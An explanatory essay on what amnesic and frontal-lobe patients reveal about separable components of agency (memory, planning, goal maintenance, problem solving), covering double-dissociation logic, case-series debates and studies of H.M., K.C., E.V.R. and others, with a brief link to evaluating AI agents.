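# What amnesia and frontal lobe patients reveal about the separable components of agency

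## How can a brain injury show that two abilities are separate?

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals over time by choosing and carrying out actions, and by adjusting them as circumstances change. Brain injury can damage some parts of agency and spare others, even though it looks like a single ability in a healthy adult. Some patients can no longer form new memories but still reason well, while others remember and reason well but cannot keep to a goal through an ordinary afternoon. Neurologists and psychologists study such patients to identify the components of agency, which are abilities that contribute to it and that a person might lose or gain without the others changing. Identifying these components also matters to people who assess AI agents (language models placed in software that lets them take actions, use tools and work through many steps), since an agent might be strong in most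 components and fail because it lacks one.

Cognitive neuropsychology, which took shape in the 1960s, studies injured minds to learn how healthy ones work. Researchers record what a patient can and cannot do, then ask what arrangement of parts in a healthy mind would produce that pattern when damaged. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), defends this as ordinary science, which uses no special logic and can reach wrong conclusions.

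### The two injuries

The hippocampus is a curled ridge of tissue deep inside each temporal lobe, the part of the brain beside the ear. Damage to both hippocampi and the tissue around them causes amnesia, which here means the inability to form lasting new memories of facts and events. The review *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* lists causes including head injury, surgery for severe epilepsy, lack of oxygen, infection with the herpes simplex virus, and Korsakoff's syndrome, which follows long alcohol abuse. The condition usually lasts. *Complete Bilateral Hippocampal Diffusion Restriction and Reversible Amnesia* cites a series of 16 patients with damage on both sides in which every survivor still had amnesia at follow-up, up to 20 months later. However, the report's own patient, a drug user, improved a good deal within a year.

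Amnesia can be hard to notice from the outside. K.C., a patient described in *Memory as Social Glue*, lost almost all of both hippocampi, along with other brain tissue, in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He kept his intellect, language, working memory and executive function, which covers planning, switching between rules and controlling one's own behaviour. Visitors find him polite, friendly and rather reserved, and he seldom starts a conversation. The damage shows in the activities such people can no longer keep up. One of the four patients in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* was studying for a PhD when an inflammation of the brain injured both hippocampi. His verbal IQ afterwards was 116 and his executive functions were normal, but he had to give up the degree.

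The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, ahead of the areas that control movement and produce speech. Blows to the head, strokes, tumours and tumour surgery commonly damage it. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes three syndromes that depend on where the damage lies. Injury to the outer side makes it hard to come up with ideas and to hold or change a rule. Patients with injury to the inner surface, where the two halves of the brain face each other, become apathetic and may barely speak or move. Injury to the underside changes the personality, often towards impulsiveness and irritability. The label "frontal patient" covers all of these people, so anyone assessing a claim about what frontal patients cannot do needs to check where the tested patients' damage was.

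The best-known modern patient with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes is E.V.R., an accountant who had a large tumour removed at 35. Two years later his verbal IQ was 120 and his score on a standard memory scale was 140, where 100 is average. Meanwhile, he had lost his savings in a building venture with a man his old firm had dismissed, and one employer after another had fired him for lateness and disorganisation. He spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. After one assessment, clinicians concluded from his test results that he had no neurological problem and that psychotherapy would help.

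### Four abilities in one dinner

Someone cooking dinner for guests at eight o'clock uses memory, planning, goal maintenance and problem solving, the four abilities at issue.

The cook uses *memory* to recall that one guest mentioned a nut allergy last month, and to recall salting the soup twenty minutes ago. Both are examples of episodic memory, which is memory for particular events with their time and place. People with amnesia typically keep their working memory, a separate ability to hold and manipulate a small amount of information in mind at one moment, such as "300 grams" on the walk from the recipe to the scales.

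*Planning* is working out a sequence of actions before carrying it out. For example, a cook whose roast needs two hours in the oven and then a rest might work out that it must go in by half past five and that the shopping must be done before then.

*Goal maintenance* keeps a goal or rule in control of behaviour until the person has met it. For example, a cook who answers the phone while making dinner goes back to the stove after the call instead of sitting down with the newspaper.

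The cook uses *problem solving* to find another way to feed six people when the oven breaks and there are only two gas rings and a raw joint of lamb. Psychologists call the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence, and measure it with tests such as completing abstract patterns.

Losing any of the four abilities could lead a cook to burn a roast. The cook may forget the roast, time it badly, or stay in the next room despite being able to say that the meat is in the oven and should come out. Because observing the mistake does not show which ability failed, researchers use tests that rely more on one ability than another, and they compare patients with one another.

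### Why one patient is not enough

When a patient does badly on two tests, neuropsychologists call this an association. The patient may have lost one ability that both tests depend on, or two separate abilities. Two unrelated abilities may depend on adjacent areas of the brain, and then most strokes or viral infections that destroy one will destroy both.

A patient who passes one test and fails another shows a dissociation, but both tests may still rely on the same ability if one is harder. Suppose all mental work draws on one general capacity, and that task A needs 40% of a healthy person's supply while task B needs 70%. A patient left with 50% after an injury will pass A and fail B, despite having lost only some of that general capacity. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) compares this to walking and running. Many people can walk but can hardly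 run, and this doesn't mean that running uses a different pair of legs.

A second patient, Jones, passes B and fails A. If both tasks relied on a single capacity, Jones would need to have at least 70% of it left to pass B and less than 40% to fail A, which is impossible. Changing the thresholds does not help, because anyone who can do the task that needs more of the capacity can also do the one that needs less. Together, Smith and Jones form a double dissociation. Chater and Ganis point out that nobody can run but not walk, whereas some people can throw but not run because they have broken a leg, and others can run but not throw because they have broken an arm.

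The argument also holds for real tests, which give scores rather than passes and fails. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof, due to Schmidt and Biafora. Suppose a patient has an amount *p* of a single capacity and scores *f*(*p*) and *g*(*p*) on two tests. The functions can have any shape, as long as neither score ever falls as *p* rises. If Smith beats Jones on the first test, Smith must have more *p*. If Jones beats Smith on the second, Jones must have more *p*. These conclusions contradict each other, so no theory with one underlying capacity can account for the two patients.

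What does matter is comparing the right pair of numbers. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, show how easily this goes wrong. They imagine two patients who differ only in how much of one capacity they have left, 75% in one and 30% in the other. Scores on task X fall in step with capacity. Scores on task Y hardly suffer until about 30% of the capacity has gone, and then they collapse. With made-up but plausible scores for Y, the results might look like this:

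| Patient | Capacity left | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly injured | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| Severely injured | 30% | 30 | 10 |

The mildly injured patient does better than the severely injured patient on both tasks. But the mildly injured patient does better on Y than on X, while the severely injured patient does better on X than on Y, and this reversal could be mistaken for evidence that the two abilities are separate. Davies credits the psychologist Tim Shallice with seeing that researchers must compare the patients with each other on each task. One patient must do better than the other on the first task and worse on the second. It is not quite enough for each patient to score in the normal range on one test and below it on the other, because the two patients' scores on a given test might still be close together, on either side of the cut-off.

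Two patients who did meet the standard changed the theory of memory. In the 1960s psychologists generally held that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should impair both. The surgical patient H.M., who had a normal short-term span but formed no new long-term memories, was consistent with this view. Then Elizabeth Warrington found K.F., who had a head injury and could repeat only the first of two digits, but learned new word pairs at a normal rate. When Warrington described the case to Shallice, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible". They published it together, and psychologists came to accept that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

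### What the pattern cannot settle

Ruling out a single capacity is informative, but it doesn't show that two abilities are separate. Chater and Ganis illustrated the difference with an electronic circuit of seven logic gates that stores one bit of information. The circuit can either copy a stream of *a*s and *b*s as they arrive or hold on to one letter and ignore whatever comes next. They broke the circuit in every way they could and recorded the results. Five faults abolished only copying, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both.

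To the extent that the circuit has large parts at all, one lets the input through or blocks it, and the other stores and emits the latest letter. Copying and holding each use both parts. Any neuropsychologist would infer from those figures that the circuit has separate modules for copying and holding, which it does not, and the double dissociation even seems to rule out the correct description.

Davies accepts such possibilities and adds others. Both tasks might use the same two components, with one task depending more on the first component and the other more on the second. Partial damage to either component would then impair one task more than the other, and which task suffered more would depend on the component damaged. A double dissociation can also occur without separate components. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show one, although nobody thinks each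 part of the field has its own visual system. Simulated neural networks with no separate parts can produce the pattern too. He responds that a double dissociation is evidence rather than proof. As in any science, the evidence shifts the balance between competing explanations, and the explanation in terms of separate parts must still be better than the others.

This seems right, but it relies heavily on the rest of the evidence, and examining a patient's errors more closely may not be enough. Chater and Ganis also examined how the broken circuits went wrong. Many got stuck on one letter, and two alternated endlessly between *a* and *b* when they should have held one of them. Chater and Ganis used these errors to draw more detailed diagrams, but the diagrams still bore no relation to the real circuit. Another possible source of evidence is the location of the damage. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who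 introduced the term double dissociation in 1955, required the two patients to have injuries in different places. Later researchers dropped that condition because they were interested in the mind rather than the brain. Chater and Ganis want researchers to consider anatomy again, and Davies allows that it can strengthen the inference.

### What the inference takes for granted

Even the modest version of the argument depends on the assumption that the mind has somewhat independent parts that an injury can remove. Its other assumptions are more questionable when applied to agency.

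One assumption is that healthy brains are organised alike. Otherwise, K.F.'s memory might have been organised unusually even before his injury. Researchers can rarely check this, because they meet their patients only after the injury. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, discuss 51 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of what words mean. As the patients lost that knowledge, they also lost the ability to read aloud irregular words such as "pint". Five patients did not fit this pattern, and three of those read irregular words better than their knowledge of meaning predicted. The research team suggested that these three had relied less on meaning to read before they fell ill. Lambon Ralph and colleagues, who belonged to that team, concede that they had no evidence for this.

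Another assumption is that an injury can remove or weaken a part but does not add a new one, and that the remaining parts go on working as before. Patients may still compensate by using intact parts in a new way. This is compatible with the assumption, but it means that a normal score can hide a real deficit. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, a brain-imaging study of a patient called J.B., supports this assumption for the short-term memory of speech sounds. It leaves open whether the assumption also holds for executive functions, which include planning and goal maintenance.

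The case of K.M. challenges the assumption that a brain injury simply removes whatever the damaged part did. K.M. fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes. He developed severe epilepsy, became violent, and would set out to post a letter and forget to post it. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of both frontal lobes. Two months later his IQ score had risen from 83 to 94. Practice and a change of test form may explain some of that rise, but by all accounts he also became pleasant company, and he later served in the army. Loring and Meador's explanation is that the scarred tissue had been disrupting the healthy tissue around it. On this account, K.M.'s behaviour before the operation showed the effects of a malfunctioning part that was still connected, rather than the effects of lacking that part.

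Finally, no test measures only one ability. A memory test also depends on attention, understanding the instructions and caring about the result. Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, doubt that researchers can usually design two tasks that differ by a single process, because adding a process tends to change how people direct their attention or how hard they try. Researchers try to reduce this problem by using many tests that share one demand but differ in their other demands.

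Test results from K.C. and E.V.R. show only a single dissociation. K.C. kept his executive function but could not form new memories. E.V.R. had a superb memory, and he passed the executive tests too. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning and the patient has to work out the new one, he completed all six stages in 70 sorts. He had severe problems in daily life, but people with amnesia usually need help there as well. A double dissociation would require a task that E.V.R. fails and K.C. passes, with scores from both men.

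### One patient or many

Many neuropsychologists have refused to average results across patients, although averaging is the obvious way to keep individual oddities from distorting the findings. Alfonso Caramazza argued in the 1980s that averaging makes sense only if every patient in the group has the same damage in every respect that matters, which no researcher can assume. If five of ten frontal patients plan badly but stick to their goals, and the other five plan well but drift from theirs, the group average shows a moderate deficit in both abilities, which none of the ten patients has.

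Close study of a single patient can show that someone can lose one ability and keep another, which refutes any theory that rules out that combination. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) give an example in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*. Several studies had found that patients who struggle to read invented words also struggle to manipulate speech sounds, and some researchers concluded that the trouble with sounds causes the trouble with reading. But another patient, H.B., manipulated speech sounds as poorly as any of those patients and still read invented words at normal speed and accuracy. Whatever links the two abilities in most people, the deficit with sounds can occur without the deficit in reading.

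A single patient cannot show how common a pattern is or how far it generalises, which Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, gives as a main reason for studying groups. A single case can also mislead if it is poorly described. Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his skull in 1848, is now the standard example of frontal damage changing personality. But Loring and Meador note that for twenty years medical writers cited him as evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the most widely read report described him as fully recovered in body and mind.

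Many researchers now prefer a compromise, the case series, in which a number of patients take the same tests and the researcher reports each patient's results separately. Lambon Ralph and colleagues think this is generally better than studying a single case. One patient gives no basis for estimating how much patients vary, and an endless series of single cases, seldom tested on the same materials, may never add up to progress. They also worry about selection, because the patients described in journals tend to be those who show a clean pattern. They cite a study of verb endings that began with 50 patients who had the same broad type of language loss. Only 10 showed the effect under investigation, and they think earlier work on the effect had rather glossed over this.

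To quantify this worry, Bates and colleagues compared how well 157 patients from a Rome hospital, most of them with strokes in the left half of the brain, could name objects and actions. Textbook cases show that either skill can be impaired while the other is relatively spared. But no patient in this group scored at least one standard deviation above the group's average on one skill and at least one below it on the other. If the two skills were unrelated, chance alone would have produced nine or ten such patients. Only 20 patients scored above average on one skill and below average on the other, compared with about 79 expected by chance.

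The skills go together in most patients (the correlation was 0.84), so the textbook cases are not typical. The expected numbers also show that when tests correlate weakly, whether because the abilities are unrelated or because the tests are unreliable, striking dissociations turn up by chance, and a clinic that sees enough patients will find some to publish. Rather than give up on dissociations, Bates and colleagues want researchers to judge each patient's gap against how closely the two scores normally go together, because even a modest gap may be remarkable when the tests are highly correlated.

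Nickels and colleagues reply that a case series involves selection too. If a researcher recruits only people who read badly and finds they are all poor with speech sounds, the sample could not have included someone like H.B. They also point to a survey by Castles and colleagues of some 3,000 young readers not selected for reading trouble. About a tenth read invented words normally and irregular real words very badly, and others showed the reverse. These clean patterns appeared without selection, although in children learning to read rather than adults with brain injuries.

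The objection about selection also weakens some claims more than others. E.V.R. and a few other patients whom somebody found striking cannot establish what frontal patients are generally like. But one genuine case is enough to show that a person can have an excellent memory and still be unable to manage their life. For a case to count as genuine, Nickels and colleagues require the result to be robust and replicable, so that neither a bad day nor an alternative strategy for the test could explain it. Meeting that standard for one person can take months or years of purpose-built experiments. Medina and Fischer-Baum report that some journals that used to publish single-case studies no longer accept them.

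## What can people do who no longer form new memories?

Henry Molaison, known as H.M., is the most famous person with amnesia. He had more than 50 major epileptic seizures a year, and in 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to control them by removing the inner part of both his temporal lobes. The operation took most of both hippocampi, along with the amygdalae, two small neighbouring structures involved in emotion. His major seizures fell to about one every two or three years, but the operation left him with severe amnesia.

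H.M.'s IQ rose from 104 shortly before his operation to 112 two years after it and 118 in 1962, according to Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*. They suspect that he did better because he was having fewer minor seizures, which had previously interrupted him up to 12 times in a two-hour test session. But he scored only 64 on a memory scale in 1962. He could repeat six digits and understood jokes that depend on a double meaning. He also found faces in broken-up black and white patterns faster and more accurately than all eight healthy people of his age who took the same test.

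Even so, H.M. could not look after himself. In 1966 his father took him to see his mother in hospital three times in a week. A few hours after the third visit he remembered none of them, although he felt uneasy and wondered whether something was wrong with one of his parents. By the next day the unease had gone too. "Every day is alone in itself," he once said. After spending his weekdays for six months mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, he could not describe the job. But he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years after the operation, so he did retain a little with enough repetition.

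### Mazes and crosswords

Milner tested H.M.'s learning with a board of metal bolt-heads. The person being tested moves a stylus from one bolt-head to the next, hears a click after each wrong move, and has to discover and remember the correct route, which has 28 choice points. Healthy people of similar age and intelligence master it in fewer than 25 trials. H.M. did not improve in 215 trials over three days.

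A route with 28 choices is much too long to hold in working memory, so Milner and colleagues tried shorter ones. They covered most of the board, leaving a path with eight choice points, but H.M. still made little progress in 125 trials. When they covered more of the board, leaving a very simple route, he made three perfect runs in a row after 155 trials. He relearned this route much faster on later days, even after a six-day gap, though he always made mistakes at the start of a session. When the researchers uncovered the eight-choice path again, he did no better on it than before, although both routes began at the same bolt-head.

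Fitting a route into working memory helped H.M. but was not enough for him to learn it reliably. He also practised a shortened maze, with five choice points, that he could feel but not see. His errors fell over ten days, but in 300 trials he never managed three perfect runs in a row. Unlike frontal patients on this kind of task, he did not repeat a mistake within a single trial. It seems he could use what he had just found out, but lost most of it before it could help him on later runs.

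Crosswords suited H.M. better. He took them up at about 15 and was still doing two or more a day in his seventies, when Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues wrote puzzles for him (*Puzzling Thoughts for H.M.*, 2004). On one that relied on knowledge from before his operation in 1953, he filled in 86% of the squares correctly, compared with an average of 90% for healthy people of his age and schooling on their first attempt. On another, about people and things from after 1953, he scored 22%, compared with their 66%. The only clues he solved in that puzzle were a few that relied on older knowledge, which the researchers had included to keep him from getting frustrated.

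A third puzzle paired new clues with old answers. For example, one clue was the childhood disease that the Salk vaccine treated. The answer was polio, which H.M. had known about long before there was a vaccine. After each attempt he corrected his grid from an answer key. Over five days his score rose from about 20% to about 45%, and he learned six of the new links between clue and answer. Six months later his score was back near 20%, and it then improved by a similar amount.

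Skotko and colleagues conclude that H.M. could learn new facts, at least for a while, when he could connect them to something he already knew. They acknowledge that he may only have learned to respond to those exact clues. When they gave him just the older part of each clue, such as "male American dancer" for Astaire, he filled in 17% of one grid and 10% of another. These scores make it less likely that he had been solving the clues from old knowledge alone, but they are consistent with his having learned either the facts or only the responses.

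### Solving a problem within one sitting

The cards in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which E.V.R. passed, vary in the colour, shape and number of their figures. The person places each card in a pile and learns only whether the choice was right. After ten correct choices in a row, the sorting rule changes without warning, for instance from colour to shape. The full test has six stages and uses each of the three rules twice.

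H.M. completed four stages in 1955, while small seizures were still interrupting him, and made no more errors than a healthy person. In 1962, with no memory of the earlier test, he completed all six in 84 cards. At the end he thought that he had sorted by the same principle throughout, although he had been changing it.

These results help supply the double dissociation that the cases of K.C. and E.V.R. could not. Milner and colleagues compared K.M., the man who had lost about a third of both frontal lobes to surgery, with H.M. and two other people with amnesia. K.M. kept sorting by rules that no longer applied, which the other three rarely did. The researchers also showed each patient 12 photographs of faces and, 90 seconds later, asked them to pick those faces out of 25. K.M. made one mistake, while the people with amnesia did badly.

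The card test may overstate the abilities of people with amnesia, however. Milner and colleagues thought that H.M.'s memory loss probably helped him, because he quickly forgot a rule once it had stopped working. The fact that he made few errors by sticking with an old rule is therefore weak evidence that he was good at giving one up. But he could not have found the new rule just by forgetting the old one. To finish the test, he had to work out the rule from the examiner's responses and follow it for ten cards, six times over.

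H.M. did poorly on some tasks that draw on reasoning. He had trouble finding a simple shape hidden in a tangle of lines, perhaps because he had to keep the shape in mind while searching. In his seventies he solved none of 25 anagrams on a test where people of his age and schooling averaged 14. These low scores are uncertain evidence about amnesia itself, because some of them may be due to his limited education, slight damage outside the memory areas or decades of epilepsy medication.

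### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move five discs, the player has to move the top four to the spare peg, then move the largest, then put the four back on top of it. Four discs take at least 15 moves, so five take at least 15 + 1 + 15 = 31. In general, *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

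In 1981 Neal Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported that H.M. got better at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle over days of practice without remembering that he had ever seen it. Psychologists already knew that people with amnesia can learn physical skills. H.M., for example, had learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. If he could learn the Tower of Hanoi in the same way, then a person could also get better at solving a problem with no memory of the practice. Many researchers went on to use the puzzle to test this kind of learning.

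Later results did not support this. The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a study by Butters and colleagues in which six people with amnesia practised the five-disc puzzle on two consecutive days and did not improve as healthy people did. Beaunieux and colleagues then found that one patient with Korsakoff's syndrome learned a three-disc version as quickly as ten healthy people. But that version takes only seven moves, so a player may be able to work it out afresh each time.

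*The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia* (Winter, Broman and colleagues, 2001) describes M.S., a patient with hippocampal damage who improved normally at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle within each day's session but poorly from one day to the next. Later he solved the puzzle using a rule about odd and even numbers. The usual form of this rule is to move the smallest disc first to the target peg if the number of discs is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even. Winter and colleagues infer that M.S. had been consciously looking for a method all along and forgot overnight what he had worked out during the day. They advise against testing unconscious skill learning with any puzzle that can be solved by a rule.

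Corkin herself came to doubt the original finding, and in 2001 she and Xu reported that H.M. and another person with severe amnesia could not learn the puzzle. This settles most of the dispute against the early reports, but the patients' reasoning still looks fairly good. M.S. could make progress on a hard problem and eventually solve it, though he could not rely on being able to build on the previous day's progress.

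### Gambling without remembering the losses

People cannot reason out the solution to some problems, such as the Iowa Gambling Task, in one sitting. Antonio Damasio and colleagues designed the task for people who, like E.V.R., make ruinous decisions after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

The player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. In *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, decks A and B pay $100 a card and decks C and D pay $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, the penalties total $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D, so the player loses $250 overall with A or B and gains $250 with C or D. Because the penalties vary, a few cards are not enough to tell a good deck from a bad one.

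Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, compare how the two kinds of patient play. People with ventromedial damage come to prefer the bad decks, while people with hippocampal damage develop no preference. The hippocampal patients seem to react only to the latest card, leaving a deck when it costs them money.

Players who favour the bad decks lose more money than players who favour none, but their preference is evidence of memory, because they must have learned something about the decks to favour any of them. Rubin and colleagues make a similar argument from a patient with damage to both the hippocampus and the amygdala. People with damage to the amygdala alone also tend to favour the bad decks, but this patient favoured none. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus contributes at an earlier stage, by keeping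 track of which choices led to which outcomes, and that other regions use this information to choose a strategy.

Not every person with amnesia fails to learn to prefer the good decks. *Remembering and feeling* (Turnbull, 2018) describes S.L., an 85-year-old woman with amnesia after a stroke. Turnbull and a colleague found that she developed a normal preference for them. At first she was polite to the researchers and unsure who they were. In later sessions she greeted them warmly, though she still had no idea that she had done any tasks with them. Turnbull thinks that people with amnesia can learn what feels good or bad without remembering why.

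An earlier study had found that six people with hippocampal damage did not learn the task, but its equipment for measuring bodily responses required a ten-second wait between cards. S.L. had played without a wait, so the delay might have explained the difference. Gupta, Duff and colleagues (2009), in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*, therefore tested five patients twice, once with a six-second wait and once with none. Healthy people gradually moved to the good decks both times, but the patients did not do so either time.

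At least one person with amnesia, K.C., seems to have played the Iowa task badly because he had trouble learning the decks, not because he was reckless or could not imagine the consequences of losing. *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour* (Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, 2016) reports that K.C., who could not imagine his own future at all, did not learn to prefer the good decks. But on a second gambling game, which makes no demands on memory for facts and events, he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk.

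S.L. remains an exception. If her result is robust, somebody can learn the decks without being able to recall the losses, however many other patients fail. But hers is one success among many failures, so it needs repeating before we can draw that conclusion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) also points out a weakness in the comparison between the two patient groups. Several bundles of nerve fibres connect the two regions, and an injury to one can cut it off from the other. Even so, it is hard to see how a shared disconnection would make one group favour the bad decks and leave the other with no preference.

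### Choosing between familiar snacks

If people with amnesia only have trouble forming new memories, they should have no trouble with choices that depend on old knowledge. Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, tested this on six people with damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it, and on 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal IQ. The participants first bid for familiar foods in an auction, to show how much they valued each one. They then saw the foods in pairs and chose the one they preferred. As a comparison, they judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow.

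The two groups judged the dots about equally fast and equally well. When choosing between foods, the people with amnesia took almost twice as long as the others, and their choices agreed less often with their own bids. The extra time did not make them more consistent, but they still tended to choose the food they had valued more, so they were not guessing.

Bakkour and colleagues suggest that when two foods are close in value, people look for more evidence to help them choose, such as by comparing the foods' features or imagining eating them. On this account, people with amnesia keep trying to come up with such evidence, fail, and fall back on a rough sense of what they like. A brain-scanning experiment with 30 healthy young adults fits this explanation, as activity in the hippocampus rose more with decision time for the foods than for the dots. Bakkour and colleagues acknowledge that neither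 experiment identifies what the hippocampus was contributing. They also found that one feature of the patients' timing fitted a simpler strategy, in which people choose quickly when they strongly like or dislike one of the foods and otherwise choose slowly and erratically.

The result comes from only six patients, whose injuries had several causes, including a stroke, an infection and lack of oxygen. It still counts against the view that amnesia leaves all other thinking untouched. Rubin and colleagues describe a larger deficit on a test of creativity. Given ten minutes to write down uses for cardboard boxes, one person with amnesia came up with two, recycling them and making a fort, while a healthy person of similar age, education and IQ came up with 26. Forgetting earlier answers does not easily explain the difference, because they were on the page. Rubin and colleagues argue that the hippocampus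 also helps people recombine what they already know.

So it is too generous to say that people with amnesia reason well in general. They can do well on problems with clear rules and visible feedback, but much worse when they have to think of the possibilities themselves. The difficulty was milder in the snack experiment, where the patients made sensible choices and mainly needed more time.

### When experience has to add up

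People who no longer form new memories fail most clearly on problems that require experience accumulated over many attempts. Card sorting requires only the examiner's last few responses, which working memory can hold, but choosing between the Iowa decks requires combining wins and losses from dozens of cards. To learn the long maze or the five-disc Tower of Hanoi over several days, a person must retain something from the previous attempt.

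People who no longer form new memories can still learn some skills, because the brain has other ways to learn from experience. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues trained 28 people with amnesia to keep a pointer on a moving target, and all 28 learned normally. After 80 trials on the full version of the maze that he felt with his hand, H.M. made as many mistakes as at the start, but he got through it faster.

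Some learning that looks more intellectual survives too. In a weather prediction game, players use a few patterned cards, each only partly reliable, to guess whether rain or sunshine will follow. Rubin and colleagues note that people with amnesia can learn this game. People with Parkinson's disease show the reverse pattern, remembering the training sessions but failing to learn the game. In *Long-Term Retention of Computer Learning by Patients with Memory Disorders* (Glisky and Schacter, 1988), people with amnesia learned to operate a computer and kept the skill for up to nine months.

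Slow practice cannot make up for lost memory on every kind of problem. Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, showed H.M. and another person with amnesia pairs of objects in which one object always brought a reward. Monkeys with similar brain damage can learn such pairs by repetition, but the two patients learned little or nothing. Rickard and Grafman (1998), in *Losing Their Configural Mind*, used a task that works like rock, paper, scissors. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no item is good or bad in itself, and the player has to learn the combinations. Healthy people found this easy. Four people with amnesia never learned it despite long practice, although they did learn a comparison task that did not depend on combinations.

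People with amnesia are therefore most likely to fail at a problem when solving it depends on particular facts or outcomes that are too many or too old for working memory and that repetition does not turn into a habit. Many everyday problems are like this. Someone managing money has to know which bills they have paid, and someone doing a job has to know what they agreed with a colleague last week. A diary can hold some of this information, but without such aids, even a person with amnesia who thinks well has to begin each day without it.

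## Does planning depend on memory, on the frontal lobes, or on both?

Two patients with amnesia, K.C. and H.M., had difficulty describing what they might do in the future. In work published in 1985, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he might do the next day. *Episodic Future Thinking* (Addis and Schacter, 2025) reports that K.C. could not answer and described his state of mind as "blank". When a researcher asked H.M. in 1992 what he thought he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports that he answered other questions about his future with something from the distant past, or not at all.

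Planning draws on several abilities that an injury might affect separately. A cook with guests coming at eight has to value the evening enough to give up the afternoon for it, and has to work out the steps, such as when to shop and when to put the roast in the oven. The cook may also picture the guests around the table and notice that there is one chair too few. K.C. and H.M. could not picture the next day, but this does not show that people with amnesia cannot plan, because it leaves open whether the two men could value a future reward or work out a sequence of steps.

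### Imagining a beach

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five men with amnesia after damage to both hippocampi and compared each with two healthy men of the same age, education and IQ. The patients had an average verbal IQ of 103 and normal executive functions.

Each man described ten imagined scenes. Seven were everyday settings, such as a pub, a museum or a tropical beach. The other three were events that might happen to him: something at Christmas, something next weekend and a meeting with a friend. He had to invent each scene instead of recalling one, and could go on until he had nothing to add. A card on the desk reminded him of the topic, and the examiner checked that he still remembered the task.

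The researchers scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60, using the number of details, the man's own ratings and a scorer's judgement of quality. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients gave fewer details of every kind, and less than half as many about where things were. Each man also chose from a list the statements that fitted his scene, such as "it was a collection of separate images". The researchers scored these choices from −6 for a fragmented scene to +6 for a complete one. The patients averaged 0.1 and the healthy men 3.7. The results were the same for the personal events as for the pubs and beaches.

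Forgetting what they had just said does not seem to explain the patients' low scores, because they did not repeat themselves or lose track of the task. A lack of material does not seem to explain the scores either, because one patient did no better when the researchers gave him photographs, sounds and smells that suited the scene. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting that holds the details of a scene together. Mullally and Maguire report that seven other people with hippocampal damage showed the same deficit, and that such patients can still vividly imagine a single object.

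The main scorer in the 2007 experiment knew which men were patients. A second scorer, who did not know, checked the descriptions of only two of the 15 men, though the two scorers agreed closely. Bias could have inflated the difference between the groups but probably didn't create it, because the patients themselves described their scenes as fragmented.

One of the five patients, P01, did as well as the best of the healthy men. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes him as a former industrial biochemist who had a brain infection at 34. He lost nearly half the volume of both hippocampi and had almost no reliable memories of events in his own life, but he said an imagined scene came to him "in one shot, in an instant".

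Brain scans showed activity in what was left of P01's right hippocampus, including while he imagined scenes. Hassabis and colleagues suggest that he had enough working tissue to imagine a scene but not enough to remember one. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because most patients have some hippocampal tissue left, which could explain any success at imagining scenes. Whatever the reason, P01's performance shows that a person can imagine scenes richly while remembering almost nothing of his own past.

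### Patients who can imagine

There are exceptions besides P01. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* cites 2010 work by Larry Squire's group, which found that people with hippocampal damage described imagined experiences in normal detail. Squire's group then gave six such people four tasks that required mental images but hardly any memory. In one task they judged 108 statements about the colour, shape or position of things. In the others they remembered for a second where two objects had been, mentally folded a flat pattern into a cube, and mentally turned tilted letters and numbers upright.

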